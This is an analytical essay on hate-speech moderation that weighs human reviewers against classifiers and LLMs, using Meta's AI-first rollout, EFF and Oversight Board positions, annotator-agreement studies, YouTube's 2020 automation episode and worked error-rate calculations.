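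Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. Software ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they had attracted in their first ten minutes, and three reviewers independently judged those at the top. The researchers concluded that a platform could prevent most engagement with hate this way, for less than the maximum fines it risks under British or German law. They argue that cutting human review does not protect free expression, because the software then removes more legitimate speech while also leaving more hate online. When people decide, the remaining errors are errors of human judgement, which a platform can reduce through training, clear guidelines and several independent opinions on each post.

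The simulation assumes that reviewers are right. The researchers defined hateful tweets by the annotators' majority vote, which the first author checked and sometimes corrected, so their results can't show that people are right more often than software. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50. A newer model, or one trained on a platform's past decisions, might do better than GPT-5.1 did from instructions alone, but better software won't settle what counts as hateful if people can't agree on it.

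The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, favours a similar division of labour, mainly because it is concerned about people whose posts are removed. Its position has shifted since the start of the pandemic, when platforms sent reviewers home and relied more on software. Writing for EFF, York and McSherry (2020), in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*, accepted the greater use of software only as an emergency measure. They argued that software could not read nuance as people can and barely worked in some languages. Mistakes also mattered more than usual, because people at home had few other places to speak. Automation was "not a sufficient replacement for having a human in the loop". EFF gave YouTube and Twitter some credit for limiting the damage. YouTube would issue strikes only when it was highly confident that a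 video broke the rules, and Twitter would suspend accounts only temporarily. EFF asked platforms to commit publicly to restoring and expanding human review after the crisis.

By July 2026, EFF had stopped treating automation as temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) called it a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech and said the question now was under what conditions companies should use it. They also gave its benefits more weight. EFF now describes the main benefit as sparing moderators from horrific material, though it notes that the people who train the models must view similar material. It also accepts that models might become more accurate over time, but considers this unproven.

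In the second of the two July posts, York and McSherry made eight recommendations. The first is that automated tools should "help, not replace, human moderators". Software can flag and rank posts, while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. Companies should also disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, especially in languages with little training data and in conflict zones, and have people decide appeals promptly. According to leaked Meta documents cited by EFF, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. EFF still wants people to interpret difficult posts and hear appeals, but it no longer demands a return to the old arrangements.

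EFF's position leaves more room for automation than its first recommendation suggests. The group bases its proposals on the Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards under which companies should use automated removal only when they have "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process, whether or not a person also reviews the result. Read literally, this allows a very accurate system to delete a post that nobody has read. Most major platforms endorsed an earlier version of the principles in 2019, but EFF later found that only Reddit had fully implemented it.

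EFF and the Twitter researchers, Tonneau and colleagues, also disagree about the law. The researchers want regulators to fine platforms that leave hate speech up, and they think existing maximum fines are high enough to make human review the sensible choice. EFF asks lawmakers not to pass laws that would in practice force platforms to automate. Large fines for missed hate speech could have that effect if a company found it cheaper to delete everything with a high score than to hire people to read it.

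### Newer AI decides and people supervise

Meta moved towards this view in stages. It wrote in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that LLMs were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. It was already using them to take posts that were very likely harmless out of the review queue. This favoured the people who had written the posts, because the LLM could clear a post while reviewers dealt with the rest. By December 2025, Meta expected to need less human review in areas that LLMs could cover.

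The full "AI-first" plan followed in March 2026, when Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would phase in the new systems over the next few years. It would also rely less on outside contractors, such as Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026), who have done much of the content review. Meta's own experts would still make the most complex and consequential decisions.

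Meta's case rests partly on test results. In one test, AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. Meta also argues that software can detect combinations of events that a reviewer would miss. In its example, someone logs in to an account from a new location, then changes the password and profile. Each event looks harmless on its own, but together they suggest that the account has been stolen. By the same reasoning, software that processes a whole conversation might judge a quoted slur better than a reviewer who sees only one comment.

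The other reasons are coverage and consistency. Meta used to cover about 80 languages, but its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. The company can add capacity in any of these languages at short notice, and it expects the systems to learn new slang, code words and emoji meanings quickly. Thousands of reviewers inevitably apply a rule in slightly different ways. Meta says AI lets it apply human judgement more evenly across billions of posts and can take over the repetitive viewing of graphic material.

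None of the test results in the announcement concerns hate speech. Meta can check whether an account is impersonating a celebrity, since that is largely a question of fact, but whether a slur is hostile depends on who wrote it and why. The LLMs that Chance and Chang tested were poor at judging this. Success against scams is therefore weak evidence that the same systems can judge the comment about the bus.

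The plan would also make it less certain that a person will ever read that comment. If an LLM removed it, Meta's new AI support assistant could explain the removal and the appeal options to the commenter. Meta has promised to keep people involved in appeals against disabled accounts, but that promise doesn't cover appeals over a single comment.

In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars, which they thought Meta wanted to invest in AI. Meta disputed this and pointed to quality.

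According to heise online, Meta trained the LLMs partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. That is sensible, since appeals contain many of the hard cases, but a model trained this way can also reproduce the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers have tended to uphold removals of posts in African American English, for instance, the model may do so too, and more consistently. As people decide fewer cases, Meta will also have fewer new human decisions to train on when slang or policy changes.

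Meta's Oversight Board gave the plan a qualified welcome in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, 2026). Its co-chairs listed benefits that the Board had sought for years, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in neglected languages. They warned that AI still handled sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and could be biased or make things up. They asked for independent oversight "regardless of whether content moderation is conducted by people or by artificial intelligence", regular audits of real performance, and publication of the test results across different cultures and conflict zones, but they did not ask Meta to have a person decide each case.

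On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into LLM moderation, which is to produce guidance for the whole industry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asked the public how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, and how appeals and audits should work. These were still open questions for the Board seven months into Meta's rollout. The Board has had confidential early access to Meta's system, so outsiders will depend on what the Board chooses, or is able, to publish.

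Some of Meta's own staff think the company has moved too fast. In June, one insider told the Financial Times that the models were removing or hiding harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. More employees spoke to the Guardian in November, and *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their account. They said layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some half their former size, and one employee who tried to reach certain teams about a problem found that they no longer existed. They also said the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that broke no rule, and that users found it harder than before to get such mistakes corrected, even if they knew someone at the company.

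Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It said users could appeal, and it rejected any suggestion of political bias.

Both accounts could be true. Results could improve on average across all policies and languages but get worse for sarcasm in Turkish or a reclaimed slur in English. The staff are well placed to see such failures, but they see the cases that go wrong, and some have watched colleagues lose their jobs. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about a sixfold rise in the monthly rate. But the count depends on who contacts the group, and some of those accounts may have broken the rules.

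Meta's published precision figures show no sign of a general collapse. On Instagram, precision rose from above 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% at the end of June 2026, by which time LLMs had taken over much of the reviewing. On Facebook, it changed little. But a decline limited to hate speech, or to languages with few users, might not show up in these averages.

### Fewer removals, at higher confidence

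A platform can protect innocent users by removing fewer posts, because any removal may be a mistake. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in a speech in January 2025. He said Meta's filters had scanned for violations of every policy and had wrongly taken down a lot of content. From then on, the filters would focus on illegal and severe violations. For less severe ones, Meta would wait until someone reported a post. The filters would also need much higher confidence before removing anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the change "means we're going to catch less bad stuff."

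The argument is strong for hate speech, which is so rare that raising the threshold prevents many wrongful labels without human review. A user report also gives the platform a signal besides the classifier's score. Free-speech groups liked parts of the approach. FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, was eager to see the results and recommended narrow, well-defined rules that a platform can enforce consistently. EFF was encouraged that Meta had recognised its automation's mistakes, including heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, and hoped the lighter moderation would extend beyond contested topics in American politics.

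Meta audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. It gave other classifiers more signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. In December 2024, before these changes, the company was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

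Part of that fall probably came from removing less. If a platform removes 1,000 posts and 150 are harmless, it can halve its mistakes by removing 500 posts with the same precision. Meta did remove less in many policy areas, including hate speech. Precision seems to have improved more modestly. The share of removals that were wrongful fell from an estimated 10–20% in December 2024 to about 10% worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, although the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of enforcement. Users whose harmless posts now stay up benefit either way, but when Meta does remove a post, the removal may not be much less likely to be a mistake than before.

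The effect on abuse is less clear. Meta reported that bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter after the change, because of a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose more and has stayed higher since.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
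| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More people sharing it, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in eighteen months, but Meta attributes much of the rise to measurement and events. It accepted that its efforts to reduce mistakes had raised the share in the second quarter of 2025, and it took measures to lower it again. This is the clearest evidence that the trade-off Zuckerberg described is real, but it concerns images and videos of violence. Meta reported no similar rise in hate speech.

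Critics doubt that Meta's figures could show such a rise. SMEX (2025), a digital-rights group in Lebanon, points out that the January changes affected how Meta assesses and reports hate speech, so the stable figures probably don't reflect what is on the platforms. A post that Meta no longer counts as hateful drops out of its prevalence figure even if people still see it. Before any results were out, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech. Meta's published figures don't suggest a rise in abuse on the scale this would imply, but they are based on the company's own narrower rules.

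Another question is whether platforms were removing too much hate speech in the first place. When Tonneau and colleagues checked their labelled tweets five months later, about 80% of the hateful ones were still online. The missing 20% included tweets that users had deleted themselves. After allowing for other differences, a hateful tweet was hardly more likely to disappear than a harmless one, whereas a scam was 29 percentage points more likely to. Such a platform can delete harmless posts while leaving most of the hate online. Acting on fewer posts addresses only the first problem, and it leaves more of the work of reporting hate to the people it targets, who may have to read it first.

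### Audits and design over single cases

Most of what happens to a post follows from decisions that the platform made before anyone wrote it, such as where to set the threshold. Evelyn Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, wants law to target those decisions. She calls moderation a project of "mass speech administration", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2022), the Harvard research centre with which she was affiliated. People often picture fair moderation as a court, in which a judge applies a rule to one post and the author can appeal to a higher judge. Douek argues that this picture is misleading and has led regulators to rely too much on giving each user the kind of review that American courts provide in free-speech cases.

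In the earlier example of a million posts, the classifier wrongly flagged 9,970 harmless ones. Suppose the platform deleted them all, a tenth of the affected users appealed, and every appeal succeeded. Appeals would correct about 1,000 mistakes, but only after those users had lost time and readers. Better training data that halved the false positive rate would prevent nearly 5,000 mistakes, including those affecting people who never appeal. Similarly, someone monitoring the error rate could have noticed the bug that briefly doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025, but a reviewer restoring one post at a time would have had little chance of recognising a fault in the system.

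Platforms can also change the consequences of a label for the user. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta expanded a scheme that lets users clear their first strike for a less severe violation by completing a short lesson on the policy. Meta reported in August 2025 that the scheme had removed more than two million strikes, and that nearly half of those who answered a question about it had not known the rule. The scheme shields many users from escalating penalties without anyone having to decide whether the label was right. Wrongly labelled users benefit too, but they have to complete a lesson on a rule they did not break, and their posts stay down.

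*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a related argument, that human oversight doesn't work. Green examined rules that require officials to supervise software in public services. The rules assume that people can protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases or inflexibility, but most research suggested that they could not do so reliably. He argues that such rules can even do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt and let its makers and buyers shift responsibility to the person overseeing it. A platform could likewise shift responsibility to reviewers who have a few seconds for each post.

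Green's evidence comes mostly from outside moderation, where the work is different. A moderator can read the whole of a short post, but an official checking a prediction about someone's future cannot know whether it will come true. His argument also applies less to reviewers who judge a post without knowing the software's label than to those who are asked to approve that label. Still, it implies that anyone who offers human review as a safeguard should have to show that it works.

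Kate Klonick, who also studies how platforms govern speech, raised a different objection, replying to Douek that scholars had been describing moderation as a system for two decades. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (Berkman Klein Center, 2023) quotes her as adding that it is not enough to call some things systemic and others not, because a system includes both "the ocean and the wave". For hate speech, this means that single cases and system design are hard to separate. A platform learns from appeals where its classifier fails, and it trains the classifier on reviewers' decisions. If it stopped examining single cases, its auditors would have less evidence.

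Audits also come too late to help a user whose post has already been removed, and they have to be independent of the system they test. Meta announced in March 2026 that it was beginning to use AI to help measure how much violating content is on its platforms. If the AI that measures hate speech makes the same mistakes as the AI that removes it, the measurements will not reveal those mistakes.

### The facts in dispute

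These positions partly reflect different values, since some people fear hate speech more than censorship and others fear censorship more. But much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate.

One disagreement is over whether people make fewer mistakes than software. Those who want people to decide assume that they do, at least on posts that depend on context, but Meta's tests suggest that software makes fewer on average. A fair comparison would have people and software judge the same posts, and someone independent of both would decide the right answers. It would also report results separately for reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and smaller languages, because both sides expect problems there.

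Human accuracy matters less if reviewers don't judge independently. A reviewer who knows that the software has marked a comment as hateful may go along with that label, a tendency known as automation bias. Three reviewers who have all seen the software's score may provide little more protection than one. Meta's plan has the same problem, because the experts who audit an LLM or hear an appeal against its decision can also defer to it.

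Appeals matter most to those who would let software act before a person reviews the post. Meta cited appeals in its answer to the staff complaints, and EFF wants humans to decide them. Appeals can catch the remaining mistakes only if users learn that their post was acted on, object and get a fresh judgement. If most wrongly labelled users never appeal, a platform has to prevent mistakes by having people read posts before it acts, removing fewer posts or improving the software.

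Tonneau and colleagues think that large platforms can afford far more human review than they pay for. But review also has harms, because hateful posts stay up while they wait for a reviewer, and reading them can damage the reviewer's health. Letting software make the final decision instead harms users whose posts it wrongly labels, and leaving more hateful posts up harms the people they target.

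## How many wrongful labels human review removes

Reviewers catch many of a classifier's mistakes but make some of their own. How well they protect users depends on how often they misjudge a post and whether they all misjudge the same ones.

### The worked example with reviewers added

In the earlier example, 9,970 of the 12,370 posts the classifier flagged were harmless. Suppose a reviewer reads each flagged post before the platform acts, and mistakenly confirms 10% of the harmless posts as hateful and clears 10% of the hateful ones. Wrongful removals fall from 9,970 to 997, and precision rises from 19% to 68%. But the reviewer also clears 240 hateful posts, so recall falls from 80% to 72%.

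The platform could also ask three reviewers and follow the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Wrongful removals then fall to about 279, precision reaches 89% and recall recovers to 78%, but reviewers have three times as much to read. If the platform removed a post only when all three judged it hateful, it would make about 10 wrongful removals but leave up more than a quarter of the hateful posts the classifier had found.

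| | Wrongful removals | Hateful posts removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 9,970 | 2,400 | 19% | 80% |
| One reviewer, wrong 10% of the time | 997 | 2,160 | 68% | 72% |
| Majority of three, each wrong 10% of the time | 279 | 2,333 | 89% | 78% |
| All three must agree, each wrong 10% of the time | 10 | 1,750 | 99% | 58% |
| One reviewer, wrong 30% of the time | 2,991 | 1,680 | 36% | 56% |
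| Majority of three, each wrong 30% of the time | 2,154 | 1,882 | 47% | 63% |

Even if reviewers are right nine times in ten, almost a third of removals are wrongful, because about four in five flagged posts are harmless. If reviewers err at the same rate *e* on hateful and harmless posts, the odds that a removed post is hateful are (1 − *e*)/*e* times the odds for a flagged post, which are about 1 to 4. That factor is 9 at an error rate of 10%, but only 2.3 at 30%. A better classifier therefore still helps after review. If half of its flags were right, reviewers with a 10% error rate would raise precision to 90%.

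### Posts that many reviewers misread

Reviewers are more likely to misjudge some harmless posts than others, but the calculation for three reviewers assumes that each reviewer has the same chance of misjudging every harmless post. The classifier has already cleared 987,030 harmless posts, including nearly all the easy ones, so those left for review are disproportionately confusing. In the Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues, these included insults and tweets that quoted hate without endorsing it, or that depended on context or unusual spelling. People find such posts hard too, so a reviewer who would rarely be wrong about a random sample of tweets could be wrong much more often about flagged ones.

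How the mistakes are spread also matters. The next table gives three invented examples of how a single reviewer could wrongly confirm the labels on 10% of the harmless posts in the queue.

| Harmless posts in the queue | Wrongful removals, one reviewer | Wrongful removals, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Each post misleads 10% of reviewers | 997 | 279 |
| A fifth of posts mislead half of reviewers, and the rest mislead nobody | 997 | 997 |
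| An eighth of posts mislead 80% of reviewers, and the rest mislead nobody | 997 | 1,117 |

A majority vote of three reviewers is more likely to be right than a single reviewer if most reviewers would read the post correctly. If reviewers are evenly split, the vote is as likely to be wrong as one reviewer, and if most would misread the post, it is more likely to be wrong. An audit that measured only the average error of single reviewers would not show which of these cases applied. Reviewers who know the classifier's verdict may also lean towards it, which would make their mistakes more alike.

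Posts about experiences of racism seem to be among those that many people misread. Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, studied posts from a neighbourhood social media platform. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including the newest LLMs at the time, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being the target of racism, and human users disproportionately flagged them for removal too. In an earlier thesis, *Won't you be my neighbor?*, Lee (2023) compared such posts with accounts of bad experiences unrelated to race. The posts about racism were still disproportionately flagged, so a general dislike of complaints doesn't explain the difference.

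The study tested ordinary users, so it doesn't give an error rate for trained reviewers, who may do better. But user reports are one of the main ways posts reach reviewers. The classifier could give a high score to the post by the woman who quoted the slur she heard on a bus, and another user could report it for the same bad reason. A platform that treated the report as independent confirmation of the score would count one mistake twice. This weakens the case for Meta's 2025 decision to wait for a report before acting on less severe violations, at least for posts of this kind.

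In a follow-up experiment, seeing such a post suppressed also made Black Americans who hadn't written it think worse of the community and of their own place in it.

Lee and colleagues also tested reframing the platform's guidelines as a remedy. The reframed guidelines made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence these posts. Better instructions can correct a misreading that reviewers have in common, which adding more reviewers with the same misreading would not do. Paid reviewers already work from detailed rules, though, so they may benefit less from new wording than users who had given the question little thought.

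### How often people agree about what is hateful

Studies of how often annotators agree provide a rough check on the 10% error rate assumed in the example. If two people judge the same post and each is independently wrong with probability *e*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*). A 10% error rate therefore implies agreement on 82% of posts.

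*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports how often annotators agreed when labelling comments for hostility towards immigrants. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments on the TikTok accounts of six German political parties, and 1,200 of the comments had more than one annotator. Pairs of annotators agreed more than 90% of the time on clear-cut topics, but only 56% to 69% of the time on contested ones. By the formula above, the error rate is at most about 5% on the clear-cut topics and between 19% and 33% on the contested ones. For posts on contested topics, the rows of the first table with a 30% error rate may therefore be more accurate than those with 10%. The real rates could be higher, because two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

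Annotators disagreed more about a comment's tone than its topic. Hakimi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.57 to 0.59 for whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and 0.43 to 0.49 for whether it portrayed them negatively. Annotators had trouble separating criticism of a policy from hostility to a group, a distinction Meta's reviewers also have to draw.

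Here too, the instructions affected agreement. In a first pilot, annotators answered a single question that combined topic, target and tone, and their agreement was only 0.175 on a similar scale. Agreement was much higher after the researchers split the question in two. A platform could make the same change to its review form without hiring anyone.

To check the majority vote, the researchers had an expert label 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers. Each vote included at least three people, and the expert disagreed with the majority on 11.7% of the comments, about four times the 2.8% error rate in the example. The sample is small and reflects one person's opinion, and the study defined hostility broadly enough to include calls for deportation. Still, the result suggests that votes remove much less error than the arithmetic for independent reviewers predicts.

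When the crowd was unanimous, the expert agreed with it 96.3% of the time. A platform could therefore remove posts that reviewers unanimously label as hate speech and send split votes to a specialist. This rule would probably miss few of the worst posts, because Tonneau and colleagues found that annotators agreed most about the most extreme hate speech.

Researchers at Stanford University dispute the assumption behind all of this, that each post has a right answer that reviewers either find or miss. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist there, said in The Stanford Daily's *‘People will always disagree’* (2021) that machine learning assumes "a single, ground-truth label", and that this assumption breaks down when people use these systems in social settings. Developers usually treat the majority's label as the truth, so a classifier that agrees with the majority scores well even if a large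 minority of annotators think it is wrong. According to the group, standard measures therefore "dramatically overstate" performance.

Votes can differ because annotators sometimes contradict themselves, labelling a comment hateful one day and a similar one harmless the next, or because they hold different views about what is hateful. A table of votes doesn't distinguish the two, so the group estimated each annotator's most consistent response, which filtered out the contradictions and left the real differences of opinion. Adding reviewers reduces the effect of self-contradiction because slips tend to cancel out. Differences of opinion remain, and the majority vote shows only what most people in that pool of reviewers believe. Tatsunori Hashimoto, another member of the group, asked which human a system should imitate, since the answer differs from person to person.

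A platform's written policy narrows these differences because reviewers have to apply it instead of their own idea of hate. But they still have to interpret it, and the measured results depend on how they do so. In late 2025, adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise by about half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this to reviewer training and workflows, as it had the earlier rise in violent content on Facebook. The figure moved this much even though nudity is usually easier to recognise than hostile intent. When a company says that its moderation of hate speech is 90% accurate, it means that reviewers following a particular set of instructions agreed with 90% of the decisions.

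### What happened when reviewers went home in 2020

The pandemic provided an accidental test of moderation with far fewer reviewers. YouTube had written about its second quarter of 2019 that software could help to flag hate speech, but that human review mattered because such content depended on context. Its software had first flagged more than 87% of the 9 million videos that YouTube removed that quarter. Reviewers normally also clear millions of machine-flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Many of those videos could have come down without reviewers, so review evidently prevents a great many removals. YouTube did not report how many of the cleared videos were harmless.

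In the spring of 2020, with its reviewers at home, YouTube let software remove more videos that nobody had reviewed, accepting that some would not break its rules. The alternative was to limit automated flagging to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violating videos up. YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), and software had found 95% of them first. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* give the numbers of appeals and reinstatements.

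| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | Less than half as many | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Removals for violent extremism | About 260,000 | 921,000 |

Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so the owner of a removed video was about as likely to appeal as before, but an appeal was twice as likely to succeed. We would expect this if a larger share of the removals were mistakes. The success rate of appeals doesn't show how large that share was, because owners appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and people who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't.

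Several other things changed at the same time. Most importantly, YouTube chose to remove content on weaker evidence, which would have caused some of the extra mistakes even with every reviewer at work. It accepted lower accuracy in "certain sensitive policy areas" and gave violent extremism and child safety as examples. Removals in those two areas more than tripled. YouTube didn't mention hate speech, and much of the increase in mistakes may have been unrelated to it.

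YouTube put extra staff on appeals, which may have affected how many succeeded. It also decided to issue fewer strikes, which gave some owners less reason to appeal. In June 2020, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, it stopped counting appeals against measures other than removal, such as age restrictions. It also corrected its reinstatement data for late 2019. None of these changes obviously accounts for a doubling of the success rate, but together they make the size of the effect uncertain.

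Facebook also sent reviewers home, and it removed 22.5 million posts for hate speech in the same quarter, but this is less informative because the figure doesn't show how many removals were wrong.

In September 2020 YouTube went back to using more human moderators. This suggests that human review had been preventing many wrongful removals across YouTube's policies as a whole. The Stanford Daily describes the episode as a failure of automated hate-speech detection, which goes further than YouTube's own account. The software of 2020 was also much weaker than today's LLMs.

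### Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes

Meta gave the 13% figure, along with the 10% rise in violations found, in reply to its employees' complaints. The 13% figure is an average from tests done since March, according to The Decoder. The statement Dupré quotes does not include the number of posts, the policies or the languages covered. It also has no definition of a mistake, which could mean only a wrongful removal or any wrong decision, including a failure to remove.

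Meta says, in general terms, that it compares an AI system's decisions with "those of our most experienced reviewers" before the system makes real enforcement decisions. Most likely, Meta treated the experienced reviewers' decisions as correct and found that the LLMs matched them more often than ordinary reviewers did. That would be an improvement for users. But if the experienced reviewers misread reclaimed slurs, for instance, an LLM that made the same errors would be scored as correct, and an ordinary reviewer who read the post correctly would be scored as wrong. The risk is greater because Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions.

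The gain is also modest in the worked example, if the figures apply to hate speech and "mistakes" means wrongful removals. One reviewer with a 10% error rate wrongly removes 997 posts. An LLM that made 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly remove about 867, and if it also removed 10% more of the hateful posts, precision would rise from 68% to about 73%. Three independent reviewers would wrongly remove only 279, though shared misreadings would reduce that advantage. Meta compared its systems with its existing human review, which may be a single hurried reading. A comparison with careful review by several people could give a different result.

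Meta gave no separate figure for hate speech. If hate speech accounted for 5% of all mistakes, hate-speech mistakes could rise by half while the total still fell by 13%, as long as other mistakes fell by about 16%. Results seem to vary between areas. If the fall of more than 60% that Meta reported for adult sexual solicitation still holds, then in some other areas the systems must have reduced mistakes by much less than 13%, or made more mistakes than people did.

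It is also unclear which model the figure describes. According to The Decoder, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Results from one model may not hold for another, even when both apply the same policy.

### Independent tests of LLMs on hate speech

Outside researchers have tested LLMs on hate speech specifically, but they usually score the models against human labels. As in the Twitter study, this can show where and in which direction an LLM departs from human judgement, but not whether the LLM or the humans make fewer mistakes.

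*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used an LLM to judge 7,838 texts that other language models had written. It matched the original human labels on 86.4% of them. It wrongly flagged 748 texts that people had labelled harmless, roughly 18% of all such texts, and missed 270 that people had labelled hateful, about 8%. A second check on 900 texts also found more wrongly flagged texts (58) than missed ones (19). As the reviewer in the worked example, this LLM would wrongly remove nearly 1,800 posts, and precision would be about 55%. That is much better than no review, but worse than a person who errs 10% of the time. Text by language models may differ from what people post, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

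Results on artificial text can greatly overstate how well a moderator performs on real posts. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), LLM moderators had an average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) of 0.92 on machine-written test sentences. On the hate-speech portion of a collection of real tweets, the F1 scores reported for four moderators ranged from 0.53 to 0.66. The models are now old, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about newer models' high scores on HateCheck. GPT-5.1's low precision on ordinary tweets is another reason.

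The German TikTok study comes closer to comparing people and LLMs directly. Hakimi and colleagues trained the same small classifiers on either human or LLM labels, then tested them on comments that several people had labelled. The classifiers trained on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, partly because they had more labels to learn from. But the LLM's labels produced the better classifier even when human judgement was the standard, so human labels are no longer clearly more useful, at least for training.

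That success depended on how the researchers asked the question. They gave the same 25,974 comments about immigration to two LLMs in several ways:

| Model and method | Comments labelled hostile | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 5,651 | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.2, one combined question | 7,847 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, with reasoning | 7,961 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, without reasoning | 8,315 | 32.0% |

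GPT-5.2 labelled 39% more comments as hostile when it was asked one combined question than when it was asked two. Only the two-question version of GPT-5.2 had the same balance of false positives and false negatives as people. The others labelled too many comments about border control and economic competition as hostile. On a platform, most of those mistakes would have affected users who argued for tighter borders, and rewording a prompt could have exposed thousands of them to removal at once. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that people remain essential for evaluating the models, even where they no longer need to supply the training labels.

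Combining several LLMs, or an LLM and a person, can correct only the mistakes they don't all make. A vote among Wang and Song's four models would not have corrected the labels on the 26 sentences that all four got wrong. People probably differ more from LLMs than LLMs do from one another, but both disproportionately flagged the accounts of racism that Lee and colleagues studied. A second opinion from either may therefore help less for the comment about the bus than for most posts.

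Clearer instructions may also help LLMs less than they help people. When Chance and Chang added definitions to their prompts, the models' justifications changed more than their decisions. A model could therefore use the new policy's wording in its justification and still remove the same posts. Of the systems they tested, only those that take their policy from the prompt responded to such changes.

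## What reviewers should and should not be shown

Three reviewers protect an author better than one only if they don't all make the same mistakes, and the information on their screens can make their mistakes more alike. A reviewer who opens the comment about the bus might also see a hate-speech score of 0.93, a colleague's vote to remove it, and the author's photograph and past strikes. Any of these could sway the reviewer before they judge the comment itself. Blinding means withholding such information, and it takes four forms.

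| What the reviewer doesn't know | Bias this should prevent | Usual method | Experiments on hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's verdict | Accepting the verdict without checking it | The screen shows no score or label | On explanations, but not on scores |
| Other reviewers' decisions | Following a colleague | Reviewers work separately and software compares their answers | On LLMs only |
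| The author's identity | Favouring or punishing certain people | The screen leaves out the name, photograph and history | On offensiveness, using the author's likely race |
| What a study is testing | Giving the answer the researchers seem to want | Researchers describe the task but not its purpose | None known |

Some tools also alter the offensive text itself, as *HateBuffer* (2025) proposes, but their aim is to protect moderators.

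### The classifier's verdict

Automation bias is one reason to hide the automated label from reviewers. Another is anchoring, in which even a careful reviewer's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see.

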